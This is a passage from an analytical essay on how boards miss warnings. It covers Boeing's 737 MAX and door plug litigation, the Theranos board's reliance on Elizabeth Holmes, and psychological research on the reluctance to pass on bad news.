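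Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's executives because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unfit to decide whether to bring those claims. The suit continued against the directors, who had known the least about MCAS. Muilenburg remained a defendant only in his role as a director. Zurn also dismissed a claim over the board's decision to treat his departure as a retirement, which let him keep stock awards worth about $38.6 million.

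Both remaining claims required bad faith, and Zurn found direct support for it in Collins's emails about Medtronic. But Collins wrote them five days after the second crash, so they are good evidence of what he thought the board should do by then and much weaker evidence of what he thought in 2017. He also wrote that he did not believe Boeing had a "systemic problem" with quality. The directors objected that no one would dare to suggest improvements after an accident if courts treated the suggestion as proof of bad faith. The objection has some force, but the emails do show that two directors knew a board could take product safety seriously, because they had seen one do so elsewhere.

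Zurn also wrote, relying mainly on interviews Calhoun gave in 2019, that the board had "publicly lied" about its oversight. The directors disputed this and quoted one of the transcripts. A reporter had asked whether Muilenburg briefed the board within 24 or 36 hours of the Lion Air crash. Calhoun said he could not give the hours, but that it was "very, very quickly". His answer was less specific than the lie the ruling describes, but it was still misleading unless there were earlier conversations, because the first message on record came a week after the crash.

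The directors mainly objected that the ruling read like a verdict. Its language is often categorical, but it could not establish what happened. Boeing had given the shareholders about 44,100 documents, and the shareholders' lawyers chose which ones to base the complaint on. The directors submitted 88 exhibits in reply. Zurn inferred that any document helpful to the directors that Boeing had not produced did not exist. This inference is normal at that stage of a case, but it does not cover phone calls and private conversations, and no director had testified. The emails and memos are fairly reliable evidence of what Muilenburg told the board in writing, but poor evidence of what the directors said to him in reply.

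Lawyers disagreed about how much the ruling had changed. The D&O Diary, a blog about directors' and officers' liability, wrote that two crashes five months apart had made the board look unusually bad, and that few other boards would face such circumstances. It also reported that Stephen Bainbridge, a UCLA law professor, thought such suits were becoming "easier and easier" to bring, even though judges called them difficult.

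### The settlement

The case settled for $237.5 million. JD Supra, a website that publishes lawyers' commentary, suggested that the ruling's harsh language might have encouraged Boeing to settle, but acknowledged that it had no way of knowing.

At the settlement hearing in February 2022, the shareholders' lawyer, Joel Friedlander, defended the deal (Delaware Court of Chancery, *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court*). He said the claim about the years before the Lion Air crash would have been very difficult to prove, because the shareholders would have had to show that a better system, set up early enough, would have stopped Boeing from building or selling the MAX with the defect. He thought the claim about the months between the crashes was stronger. But even if the directors had grounded the fleet in November 2018, Boeing would still have had to pay for the grounding and the repairs,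 so the suit could have recovered only part of the more than $20 billion the company said it had lost.

Friedlander wanted the judge to approve the settlement, so he had a reason to stress the weaknesses of his case, but his assessment fits the evidence. The directors' failure to set up a reporting system is well documented but hard to connect to the first crash. Their failure to act on what they read in the newspapers covers a much shorter period and is easier to connect to the second crash.

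The money was to come from insurance policies worth $550 million, and the shareholders' lawyers did not insist that any director contribute personally. The shareholders had sued on Boeing's behalf, so the money was to go to the company rather than the victims' families. It equaled about 1 percent of the losses and probably mattered less to Boeing than the other terms, which included mandatory safety reporting, more attention to safety measurements and an ombudsman program. An ombudsman hears complaints outside the normal chain of command and could have given the manager at Renton someone else to write to.

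### The House committee's account

A year before the ruling, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) had attributed the crashes to faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". During its 18-month investigation, the committee held two dozen official interviews and collected about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines and the FAA, so its evidence came from more parties than the shareholders' did. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

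The committee's report has no chapter on the board. It begins with a list of four senior Boeing officials, none of them directors: the head of the MAX program, the chief project engineer, the chief technical pilot and a vice president for safety. The committee was trying to explain how an unsafe plane had won approval, which mostly meant tracing decisions made well below the board. Zurn had to decide whether the directors might be liable. The two accounts differ mainly because their purposes differed, but in both, Boeing's managers withheld important information.

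The committee concluded that the chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. If so, a board safety committee might well have learned nothing useful before the Lion Air crash, even from honest managers. Boeing did not class MCAS as critical to safety, and its analyses described a dangerous failure as almost inconceivable. The directors would probably have heard that certification was going well. An experienced aviation engineer on the board might have asked whether the failure of any single part could bring down the plane, but would still have needed someone at Boeing to answer correctly about MCAS.

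After the Lion Air crash, the directors could have asked Boeing's engineers how likely another crash was before the software update was ready. Asking would not have required that much expertise, and Boeing had an estimate by then.

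## Boeing after its reforms: the 2024 door plug blowout

On January 5, 2024, a panel came off the side of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon, leaving a hole in the cabin at almost 15,000 feet. The pilots of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 turned back and landed safely. Eight of the 177 people aboard had minor injuries. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. Boeing had delivered the plane without the four bolts that keep the plug in place.

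By the time of the blowout, Boeing's directors discussed airplane safety at every board meeting. Shareholders still sued them. The judge, who had let the suit over the 737 MAX crashes proceed in 2021, dismissed these claims in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026). She wrote that the shareholders' own complaint described "a board that was attentive to safety".

Boeing's directors had received reports on many of the weaknesses behind the blowout. They had apparently not received a clear account of the weakness most closely tied to the missing bolts, although the company's managers and the FAA had dealt with it for years.

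### How the bolts went missing

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates air accidents, reconstructed what happened in the factory. According to its report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the fuselage had all four bolts when it left its maker, Spirit AeroSystems, which was then separate from Boeing.

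On September 1, 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, found five bad rivets beside the plug. Spirit was responsible for fixing them. Five days later a Spirit contractor recorded that he had replaced the rivets, but Boeing's quality staff found that someone had "just painted over" them. The contractor later said he had confused this plane with another.

To replace the rivets properly, Boeing's workers had to take out the bolts and open the plug. Boeing's rules required them to first create a removal record, which lists the steps for putting the parts back and requires an inspector to check the result. On September 17 someone noted in the factory's tracking system that "a removal needs to [be] written first", but nobody wrote one. The plug was open by the next morning, while the only member of the door team who regularly did this job was on leave.

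Someone closed the plug on the evening of September 19, when nobody from the door team was on duty. At about 6:39 p.m. a Boeing employee texted a photograph of it to a colleague during a discussion of the cabin's interior. The photograph shows three of the four bolts missing, with the fourth position out of view. The next day an inspector approved the rivet job after checking only the paperwork. There was no removal record, so the paperwork didn't show that anyone had opened the plug, and interior panels already covered it. The NTSB never learned who had opened or closed the plug.

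The factory had a working way to escalate problems. Between September 14 and 17, staff raised the rivet problem through two levels of management because they could not get access for the repair. But a missing record did not hold up production, so nobody had the same reason to escalate it.

### A problem that managers knew about

Boeing's instruction on removing parts was more than 50 pages long and devoted more text to when workers did not need a record than to when they did. Boeing substantially revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. One executive told the NTSB that the company had responded to mistakes by adding explanations, which made the instruction steadily more complicated.

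From 2018 to 2023, the instruction came up in 16 compliance cases with the FAA, nine of which Boeing reported itself. One of those nine involved a wing panel that came off in flight. Employees also filed 35 reports about the instruction between January 2019 and April 2024 through Speak Up, Boeing's confidential reporting program. Boeing sent its workers 12 alerts about removals in four years, and in June 2023 it began a formal assessment of the risk. The assessment was unfinished when the bolts went missing three months later.

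The NTSB concluded that Boeing's senior leaders had known about the problems with the removal instruction. The company's remedies did not work, though the FAA had accepted each of them. In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors recorded 68 alleged violations at Renton but did not specifically mention the removal instruction in any of them. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the deficiencies "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA, CBS News reported.

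### What reached the directors

The board met at least every two months, and managers briefed it each time on safety and quality in the commercial airplane division. Twice a year it also heard from Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer. The board's Aerospace Safety Committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, including three times in the week after the blowout. Its members had backgrounds in fields such as engineering, manufacturing and aviation, and they received several kinds of report:

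- a risk register, which tracked safety and quality risks and what managers were doing about them;
- reports on incidents involving Boeing planes, which were supposed to reach directors within 24 hours or as soon as practicable;
- updates on Speak Up and the rest of the company's safety management system;
- reports on matters needing special attention, such as the amount of rework, meaning repairs to faulty work.

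The audit committee received a yearly report on compliance risks as well. Zurn's summary of all this material makes it possible to compare what the directors heard with what went wrong at Renton:

| Subject | What managers told the directors | What happened with the door plug |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce | Boeing had a "new and inexperienced workforce" | Nobody on duty from the door team had ever opened a plug |
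| Supplier defects | Boeing was setting up about twelve repair stations for flawed Spirit fuselages | The fuselage came from Spirit with bad rivets |
| Rework | Rework had increased by 2.4 percent since 2022 | Workers opened the plug so that Spirit could redo the rivets |
| Sign-offs | Incorrect sign-offs had held "steady" from 2021 through 2023 | A contractor signed for rivets he had not replaced |
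| Removal records | The FAA had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action | Nobody created a removal record |

The directors had heard more about the conditions that made a mistake likely than about the mistake itself. The FAA's letters and notices appeared in the compliance reports for 2022 and 2023, but the shareholders did not show that the board knew what those letters and notices were about. The shareholders' lawyers had obtained Boeing's board papers and filled 95 pages of the complaint with supposed warnings from them. If the papers had contained a clear account of the removal problem, the lawyers would almost certainly have cited it.

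This looks like filtered reporting. Removals were one of a great many procedures at a company with more than 150,000 employees. A manager summarizing compliance for the board could reasonably have put them under a broader heading, and the directors would then not have seen the detail that mattered.

### Why the court dismissed the suit

The shareholders had not asked Boeing's board to bring the case, so they had to show that at least half of the directors could not judge such a request fairly because those directors faced a substantial likelihood of liability. That required detailed allegations of bad faith. The shareholders argued that the directors had ignored "dozens" of red flags reported to them and had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely or legally. As Debevoise points out, they did not claim that Boeing lacked a reporting system.

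Zurn rejected the red flags for several reasons:

1. Many of the reports described business risks, such as inexperienced workers and late parts, not violations of the law. Delaware gives directors wide freedom in deciding how to handle business risks.
2. The directors could not have ignored a warning they never saw. The mentions of FAA letters and notices did not tell them that workers were failing to keep removal records.
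3. Managers were already working on the incorrect sign-offs. They had studied the causes, introduced mandatory training and simplified some instructions, and their reports did not call for the board to act.
4. Some of the problems had no shown connection to the accident. These included debris left in planes, poor control of tools, and alleged retaliation against employees who did certification work for the FAA.

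A general risk, in her view, is not a red flag for a particular disaster. She called the reports at most "yellow flags".

The claim about production targets failed too. In December 2022 managers had rated staffing, quality, the supply chain and the condition of the factory as yellow or red risks to 737 production, and had moved the goal of 38 planes a month from the end of 2022 to the middle of 2023. Zurn took such delays as support for the directors' good faith. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, go further and say the board agreed to slow production for the sake of quality and safety. That is too generous, because the complaint attributed at least some of the changes to Boeing's inability to keep to its schedule, so they do not necessarily show that the company had become more cautious.

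### What the shareholders could fairly say

The shareholders' best evidence was managers' reports to the directors about incorrect sign-offs. Workers at Boeing stamp each step of a job to certify that they have done it properly, and the company relies on those records when it certifies that a plane is fit to fly. In 2022, managers told the directors that incorrect stamping was a continuing problem. In the 2023 report, they wrote that their efforts to fix it had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement".

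It was also a legal risk, because Boeing had promised controls on its manufacturing records in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department over the MAX. The audit committee was supposed to monitor compliance. The department later concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement, although a federal judge found it unclear exactly how.

The shareholders could also argue that the reports were more alarming together than separately. New workers were doing more repairs on flawed fuselages, and the records of their work were unreliable, which fairly describes how the bolts went missing. But those reports are much easier to pick out after the blowout than they would have been in 2023, when they were among dozens of others.

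Pressing managers about the stamps might still have helped. The managers attributed much of the problem to employees' confusion about procedures, so a director who asked which procedures confused people most might have heard about the removal instruction. Nothing in Zurn's ruling indicates whether any director asked.

The dismissal did not end all the litigation, because in December 2024 a federal court had allowed shareholders to pursue separate claims that Boeing made misleading statements about its safety oversight. Zurn held that those claims raised a different question from whether the directors had neglected their duty.

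### Why the ruling does not show that the reporting worked

Zurn had to decide only whether the complaint pointed to bad faith, not how well the directors had overseen the company. A board that read every report and misunderstood them all could still be acting in good faith.

The judge dismissed the suit partly because, she wrote, much of the safety reporting to the board "had nothing to do with the causes of the door plug blowout". An accident investigator would read that as a criticism of the reporting, since it means the board had spent much of its time on safety reports that could not have helped it prevent this accident.

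Nelles, Traps and colleagues, whose firm represented Boeing and its directors in the case, take a more favorable view in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*. They argue that reports on general risks, or on problems that managers are already fixing, may be a sign that oversight is working. Such reports do show that information is moving upward. But effective oversight should also reduce the problems, and by managers' own account the incorrect sign-offs had not decreased.

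### Too many warnings to tell apart

Boeing's lawyers told the court that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". This was a good argument against the shareholders, but it also describes a difficulty for the directors. They received reports about staffing, suppliers, debris, rework, tools, retaliation and record-keeping, usually with a plan for each. A reader could easily conclude that Boeing had many problems and was handling all of them.

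The law gives boards a reason to keep recording a diagnosis, a responsible person and a response for each risk. Debevoise notes that such records helped Boeing's defense. Ervine (2026), in *Duty of Oversight*, adds that well-documented board work may persuade shareholders' lawyers not to sue at all. The records also help managers. But if every problem comes with a plan, the plans do not help directors decide which problem to worry about.

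A short list of problems that had persisted after several attempts to fix them would probably have been more useful to the directors. The removal instruction, with its 11 revisions, and the incorrect sign-offs would have been strong candidates. The danger of a short list is that someone has to decide what to leave out, as NASA's managers did when they cut 18 pages on the O-rings to one. Choosing problems by the number of failed fixes would at least leave less to the judgment of managers who believe the latest fix will work.

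### Management's view and the factory floor

Many of the directors' reports came from Boeing's safety management system, a company-wide method for finding hazards, assessing them and checking whether the remedies work. In 2009, Boeing told the FAA that it expected only small benefits from formally adopting such a system. It agreed to adopt one in a 2015 settlement, and the system began operating in June 2021. At the time of the blowout, Boeing had not fully extended it to the 737 production line.

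None of the 15 people the NTSB asked about the system could explain what it was. They included production workers, inspectors, front-line managers and some Spirit contractors. Most took "safety culture" to mean preventing injuries at work, the same confusion that had misled BP's executives. Boeing had also never formally assessed the risk of replacing so many experienced workers with new ones, even though its directors had heard about the change.

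In a review that Congress ordered after the MAX crashes, a panel of experts found a similar gap across a larger group. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, describes a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the organization on safety culture. The panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024, mostly before the blowout, and drew on more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees, seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of company documents. Some interviewees doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. The panel focused on Boeing employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf, so its findings apply less directly to the mechanics at Renton.

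The panel also thought that Boeing paid attention only to the speaking part of its slogan "Seek, Speak & Listen", but its evidence for this was weaker. Boeing's staff had asked the panel few questions, but some said company lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them cautious. In its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing.

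It is uncertain how far fear kept people at Renton from speaking up. Most of the workers the NTSB interviewed were comfortable taking concerns to their managers, though a few worried about reprisals or doubted that a report would change anything. The agency planned a wider survey but dropped it after a seven-week strike, and concluded that it could not assess Boeing's safety culture.

In December 2023, in one of its last updates before the blowout, the safety committee learned that employees had filed fewer Speak Up reports than in 2022. Employees may have seen fewer problems or stopped expecting anyone to fix them.

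## Theranos's board and its blood tests

Theranos was a California company that sold blood tests through drugstores and said it could run them on a few drops from a fingertip. Elizabeth Holmes founded it in 2003, and in January 2022 a federal jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

Theranos's directors depended heavily on Holmes, who knew what her machines could do and misled the board about it. Boeing's directors, by contrast, had received many safety reports before the door plug blowout.

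### What the machines could do

The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that polices investment fraud, sued Holmes and Theranos in March 2018. They settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so the agency never had to prove them in that case.

The SEC (2018) described two Theranos machines. The older one, the Edison, handled one sample at a time and could do only immunochemistry, which uses antibodies to measure substances in the blood. Holmes hoped the newer one, the miniLab, would do most of the work of a conventional laboratory, but Theranos never used it to test patients.

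The miniLab was not ready when Theranos began selling tests at Walgreens stores in September 2013. Holmes and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, the company's president, fell back on the older machine. They also had engineers modify other manufacturers' analyzers to accept fingertip samples. Theranos offered more than 200 tests, and at its peak it ran them in three ways:

- 12 on its own older machine;
- 50 to 60 on the modified analyzers;
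- more than 100 on standard laboratory equipment or at outside laboratories.

Meanwhile, Holmes told investors that Theranos's own analyzer could run a full range of tests. The company raised over $700 million between late 2013 and 2015.

The complaint also alleges that Theranos fooled Walgreens executives who visited in the summer of 2013. The executives gave blood in a room full of Theranos machines, and employees ran some of the tests on the modified analyzers without telling the executives. Holmes also led them past rows of miniLabs that she had ordered staff to place in the clinical laboratory. In its separate complaint against Balwani, the SEC (2018) alleged that he made laboratory staff use code names for the outside analyzers so that other employees would not know about them. Daniel Edlin, a former employee, later testified that Theranos had concealed errors during demonstrations,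 according to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Daniel Edlin*.

### The danger to patients

A wrong blood test result can lead a doctor to treat a disease the patient does not have, or to miss one the patient does have. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which regulates American clinical laboratories, finished inspecting the Theranos laboratory in Newark, California, on December 23, 2015. According to its later sanctions letter, CMS told the company in January 2016 that its failures put patients in "immediate jeopardy". The Washington Post (2016) explained that the term means a laboratory's failings have caused, are causing, or are likely to cause serious injury or death. Inspectors therefore did not have to identify an injured patient to make the finding.

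CMS found five serious failures. The one that created the immediate jeopardy was in hematology, the study of blood cells and clotting. Business Insider's *'A very damning letter'* reported that only 95 of more than 17,000 laboratories surveyed had failed in that category. The other four failures concerned the laboratory's testing systems, director, technical supervisor and staff. In March CMS rejected the company's proposed corrections, according to Dark Daily (2016), a publication for the laboratory industry.

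One of the tests in question was prothrombin time, which measures how quickly blood clots. Doctors use it to set doses of blood thinners, and a wrong dose can cause a stroke or severe bleeding. Prothrombin time is not an immunochemistry test, so if the SEC described the older machine correctly, Theranos must have run the test on another manufacturer's equipment. The most serious finding therefore probably concerned how Theranos ran its laboratory. A director who learned that the company was using ordinary analyzers might have wrongly concluded that this was embarrassing but safe.

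### The directors and the founder's votes

Theranos's board included Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, both former secretaries of state; Bill Frist, a former Senate majority leader; and James Mattis, a retired Marine general who later became secretary of defense (Axios, *SEC charges Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes with "massive fraud"*, 2018). Gary Roughead, a retired admiral, also served. The only physicians were Frist and William Foege, a former head of the Centers for Disease Control (Kokalitcheva, *Fortune*, 2015). Neither was known for running a clinical laboratory, which is a specialty of its own.

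Holmes chaired the board and ran the company, as Muilenburg had at Boeing, but unlike him she also came to control the shareholder vote. The SEC alleged that in early 2014 she persuaded the board and shareholders to create a class of shares with 100 votes each, which only she would receive. The shareholders had a few days to decide. Afterwards she held just over half of the shares and more than 99 percent of the votes.

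Each of Holmes's shares carried 100 votes. If she held about 50 of every 100 shares, she had about 5,000 votes and the other shareholders together had about 50. With one vote per share, she would still have had a narrow majority, but she expected to lose it as the company sold more stock. The extra votes meant she could have kept control with about 1 percent of the company. A board can normally dismiss a chief executive, but shareholders elect the directors, so Holmes could have replaced any directors who tried to dismiss her.

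### Warnings that came near the board

One of the first directors to doubt Holmes was Avie Tevanian, a former Apple software executive. He watched her try the device on her own blood and sometimes remark that a part no longer worked. He expected some failures from a startup, but told ABC's *Nightline* that "it never got any better". He asked a lot of questions. According to *Good Morning America*, Holmes began to ignore him, and he eventually resigned after she had another director, the venture capitalist Donald Lucas, ask him to.

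According to the journalist John Carreyrou's *Bad Blood*, the directors decided in 2008 to replace Holmes as chief executive, but she talked them out of it. If that is right, the board could have removed her six years before the new shares took away almost all of its power to do so.

The drug company Pfizer reviewed the technology that same year. According to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Shane Weber*, the Pfizer scientist who did the review testified that he had concluded the system was not ready for clinical use and that Pfizer had never endorsed it. Holmes admitted at her trial that she had added drug companies' logos to reports that Theranos sent to Walgreens. Pfizer had no reason to send its scientist's independent opinion to Theranos's directors.

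Two young laboratory employees complained in 2014, including Tyler Shultz, whose grandfather George was on the board. Shultz later told *The Wall Street Journal* that he wrote to Holmes about failed quality checks and about how Theranos tested its own accuracy. Balwani replied scornfully, and Shultz resigned. Shultz also took his concerns to his grandfather, who believed Holmes.

The other was Erika Cheung, who worked at Theranos from October 2013 until about April 2014. The Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Erika Cheung Testimony & Transcripts* summarizes her testimony to the jury. The Edison kept failing quality checks, and staff removed data points by hand. When the laboratory had to show regulators that it was accurate, it sent them results from conventional methods instead of from the Edison. Cheung raised her concerns with managers and refused to run a hepatitis C sample on the device.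 Balwani challenged her qualifications and told her to process samples without question, and she left.

Cheung later reported her concerns to CMS. The agency described its 2015 inspection as partly a "complaint survey", which suggests that complaints like hers had some effect. On cross-examination she conceded that she had mostly run experiments for others to analyze, and that the laboratory could not release patients' results while a quality check was failing. These concessions limit what she could say about how many patients received wrong results, but they do little to explain why regulators got results from other machines.

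The laboratory's director was better placed than the board to judge the tests. Adam Rosendorff, a physician, left in November 2014 because he did not want to keep defending results that he "essentially didn't have faith in", as Fortune (2021) reported from the trial. His successor, Sunil Dhawan, testified that his role was limited and that he signed validation reports without having seen the Edison run a test, according to the Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Sunil Dhawan*. If a board member had asked whether a qualified doctor had approved the tests, the truthful answer would have been yes, but it would have given almost no assurance that the tests worked.

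### What the directors believed

As head of US Central Command, Mattis proposed running the Theranos device alongside standard equipment to test its accuracy, without using it to treat anyone. The comparison was never finished. He joined the board in 2013, after retiring from the military, and invested about $85,000. He testified for the prosecution on September 22, 2021.

The Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *James Mattis Testimony & Transcripts* records that Holmes was at first Mattis's only source of information about the company. A 2013 presentation to the board left him believing that Theranos's own analyzers could run a broad range of tests. He did not recall anyone telling him that the analyzers ran only a few tests. He said this would have mattered to him, and that he would have supported delaying the launch and raising more money.

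In October 2015 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Theranos ran most of its tests on other companies' machines. Richard Kovacevich, another director, emailed Holmes to ask about this. She answered that Theranos was moving from one regulatory standard to another, according to a trial report that the blog *CRIMINAL CAPITALI$M* (2021) reposted. Mattis accepted that the reporter had caught the company "in mid-stride". Theranos used outside machines because its own could not do all the tests, but Holmes did not give the board that reason.

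Shultz and Roughead admitted under oath, in an investor's lawsuit, that they had not questioned Holmes about the allegations. Bloomberg (2017) quotes Shultz: "I didn't probe into it. It didn't occur to me." Shultz's grandson had warned him the year before.

Mattis told the court that there came a point when he "didn't know what to believe about Theranos anymore". He could not give a date, but it was around the middle of 2016, about eight months after the *Journal* article and several months after CMS had found immediate jeopardy. He left the board late that year because he expected to become secretary of defense. "Looking back now I'm disappointed in the level of transparency," he said, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Defense Chief Trusted Holmes, Says He Was Misled on Theranos* (2021).

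Holmes deceived the directors while hers was the only account they had. After October 2015 they had a second account but mostly kept accepting hers, as Boeing's directors accepted Muilenburg's account after the Lion Air crash.

### The defense's account

Holmes's lawyers argued that directors such as Mattis had partly misled themselves. On cross-examination, Mattis agreed that he had no scientific, engineering or laboratory expertise and had relied on others to judge the technology. He also acknowledged that he had assumed some of what he believed about the company. The lawyers brought up his pay and stock options as a director. His memory of several documents and meetings was uncertain.

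This argument is partly persuasive. A director who doesn't recall being told something may still have been told, and a former director of a disgraced company has an obvious reason not to remember it. Shultz also testified about the company's claims, "That's what I assumed." But Holmes gave the directors good reason to make these assumptions, and when Kovacevich asked her directly, her answer did not correct them.

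The Elizabeth Holmes Case Archive's *Elizabeth A. Holmes* covers part of Holmes's testimony. She denied pressuring laboratory staff and said that the financial projections came from assumptions in Balwani's model. She also said that she had disclosed little about the modified analyzers because the modifications were trade secrets. That might justify keeping technical details from Walgreens, which could have passed them on, but it is a poor reason for keeping them from directors, who have a duty to protect the company's secrets. Trade secrecy also cannot justify withholding the fact that Theranos ran 100 or more tests by ordinary methods. Holmes could have told the board that the company's own device ran only 12 tests without revealing how anything worked.

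The defense also disputed Rosendorff's account. It pointed to evidence that managers had been willing to deal with the problems he raised, and it questioned his record at other companies.

The jury convicted Holmes on four counts of fraud against investors and acquitted her of defrauding patients. It did not have to decide what the directors knew. A second jury convicted Balwani later in 2022. Holmes was sentenced to about 11 years in prison, and in January 2026 she asked the Trump administration to commute her sentence (ABC News, *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence*, 2026). As of September 2026, she was in a minimum-security prison camp in Texas. Her sentence had already been reduced (Adams, *Elizabeth Holmes Gets Shock Prison Release After Trump Plea*, 2026). She is due to move to a halfway house on August 23, 2027, and will continue serving her sentence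 there (Lindsay, *Elizabeth Holmes to Be Released From Prison and Sent to Halfway House*, 2026).

### What might have helped

Theranos had hardly any of the management layers that shortened and softened warnings at NASA and BP before senior people saw them. The SEC alleged that Holmes and Balwani were the company's only senior managing executives and that Holmes handled relations with the board. A faster or more complete reporting line would have taken Cheung's complaint to the two people who were hiding the problem. A hotline to the directors might have done more, but Tyler Shultz effectively had one through his grandfather, a director, who believed Holmes over him.

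An independent test of the product would probably have helped most. An outside laboratory could have taken two blood samples from each of a few dozen patients, tested one itself, sent the other to Theranos and compared the results. If the device gave badly wrong results for one patient in ten, a test on 30 patients would have had a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.9^30) of finding at least one such error. Mattis had proposed a test of this kind for the military. He agreed at the trial that the company had urgently needed a blind test of accuracy, and to his knowledge nobody completed one while he was a director.

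The outside testers would also have had to watch the device run the samples, because Theranos could have passed a comparison of results by using a good commercial analyzer, much as it did in demonstrations. A visit to the laboratory would not have been enough either, since Walgreens executives had made one without discovering the problem. The testers would have needed to choose the samples and the date, follow each sample into the device, and report to the directors without going through Holmes. Even then, they could have missed the failures in clotting tests because they would have been testing only the device. Finding those failures called for the kind of inspection that CMS carried out.

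Directors who understood laboratories would have been more likely to demand such a test. They might also have asked how many tests ran on the company's own machine, and wanted to see the supporting data. The board's two physicians evidently did not do so. In October 2015 Theranos moved Kissinger, Shultz and others from the board to a panel of counselors and created a four-member medical board. By then it had been testing patients for two years, and the medical board could only advise. Tevanian's experience suggests that one skeptical director is easy to get rid of if the others side with the founder.

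The power to remove Holmes would have mattered only if these directors wanted to use it, and there is little sign that they did before 2016. In 2008 the board reportedly had that power and intended to remove her, but backed down. By 2014 the directors' remaining options were to refuse to approve the new shares, resign publicly, or go to the regulators.

In a settlement with regulators, Holmes gave up the voting control that the board could not take from her. The SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018) announced the settlement, which also included a $500,000 penalty and a ten-year ban on running a public company. By then Theranos had been closed to patients for more than a year.

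## What the cases share: how reports lose bad news on the way up

Theranos's directors were uninformed mainly because Holmes deceived them. Deception mattered much less in the other five cases, where leaders usually missed several things for different reasons:

| Case | No channel | Stopped or softened on the way | Arrived but got little weight | Possibly avoided | Leaders deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
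| Challenger | — | Thiokol's objections to the cold | O-ring erosion and the missing backup | — | — |
| Columbia | The damage team had no official place in the program | How unsure the analysts were | The foam strike itself | Pictures of the wing | — |
| BP Texas City | — | Figures for individual refineries | Audits and studies sent to London | — | Some safety tasks falsely marked as done |
| Boeing 737 MAX | No board system for airplane safety (alleged) | The test department's letter and the FAA's risk estimate | Press reports and the FAA's warning after the first crash | The board's own investigation, which it postponed | Misleading messages from the chief executive (alleged) |
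| Boeing door plug | — | The missing removal records | Incorrect sign-offs | — | — |
| Theranos | No formal route to the board except through Holmes | Complaints from laboratory staff | Tyler Shultz's warning and the *Journal* article | Questions that directors did not ask after October 2015 | Holmes's account of the machines |

A dash in the table means there is no good evidence. In all six cases, somebody stopped or softened a warning, and leaders gave too little weight to another that reached them. This is partly because the cases are famous ones, since a disaster that nobody saw coming does not become an example of a lost warning. The 737 MAX row rests largely on allegations that no court tested.

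Most of the lost warnings were ambiguous. In her chapter of *NASA Cultures* (Vaughan, Brown and La Porte), a set of essays on the agency's accidents and reliability, Vaughan points out that NASA always stopped flying to fix a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but not for problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. She describes three ways the evidence about O-rings and foam misled people. Some of it was mixed, because a flight with little or no damage followed a bad one. Some was weak, because the damage came from circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. The rest had become routine, because damage happened so often that it looked normal.

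The FAA's estimate of how often MCAS would cause a crash is an exception. It was a very clear warning, but it apparently still did not reach Boeing's directors.

### Why people hold back bad news

Psychologists call the reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes one of the first experiments on it, which Rosen and Tesser ran in 1970. While each of 36 participants worked on a task, an experimenter came in and said that an absent participant should call home. The experimenter told some participants that the news was good and others that it was bad. An actor playing the absent participant then arrived.

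Thirty-five of the 36 people mentioned the message. Of those with good news, 82 percent also said that the news was good, but only 26 percent of those with bad news said that it was bad, even after the actor asked whether they knew anything else about the call. These people had not caused the bad news, and the actor had no authority over them.

In a 1972 follow-up by Tesser, Rosen and Conlee, the participant sat in a waiting room with two actors, one of whom was expecting news. Both actors left, the news came, and one of them returned. When the person expecting the news returned, every participant passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. When the other actor returned, 85 percent explained what the news was. People were therefore more willing to discuss bad news with someone else than with the person it affected. Similarly, during Columbia's flight, Rodney Rocha showed a colleague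 his angry email about the pictures but never sent it.

Fear of the recipient cannot be the whole explanation, because people sometimes hold back bad news from strangers too. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes experiments in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. People returned more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid.

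In Head and colleagues' own experiment, thirty-five students played middle managers who had to tell junior managers whether their budget requests had succeeded. They delivered bad news face to face more often than by telephone or memo. The news was going down the hierarchy, and the students had been told to pass it on, so the experiment could not show whether they would have volunteered it. But it suggests that people may deal with bad news quite directly when delivering it is plainly their job.

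### Telling the boss

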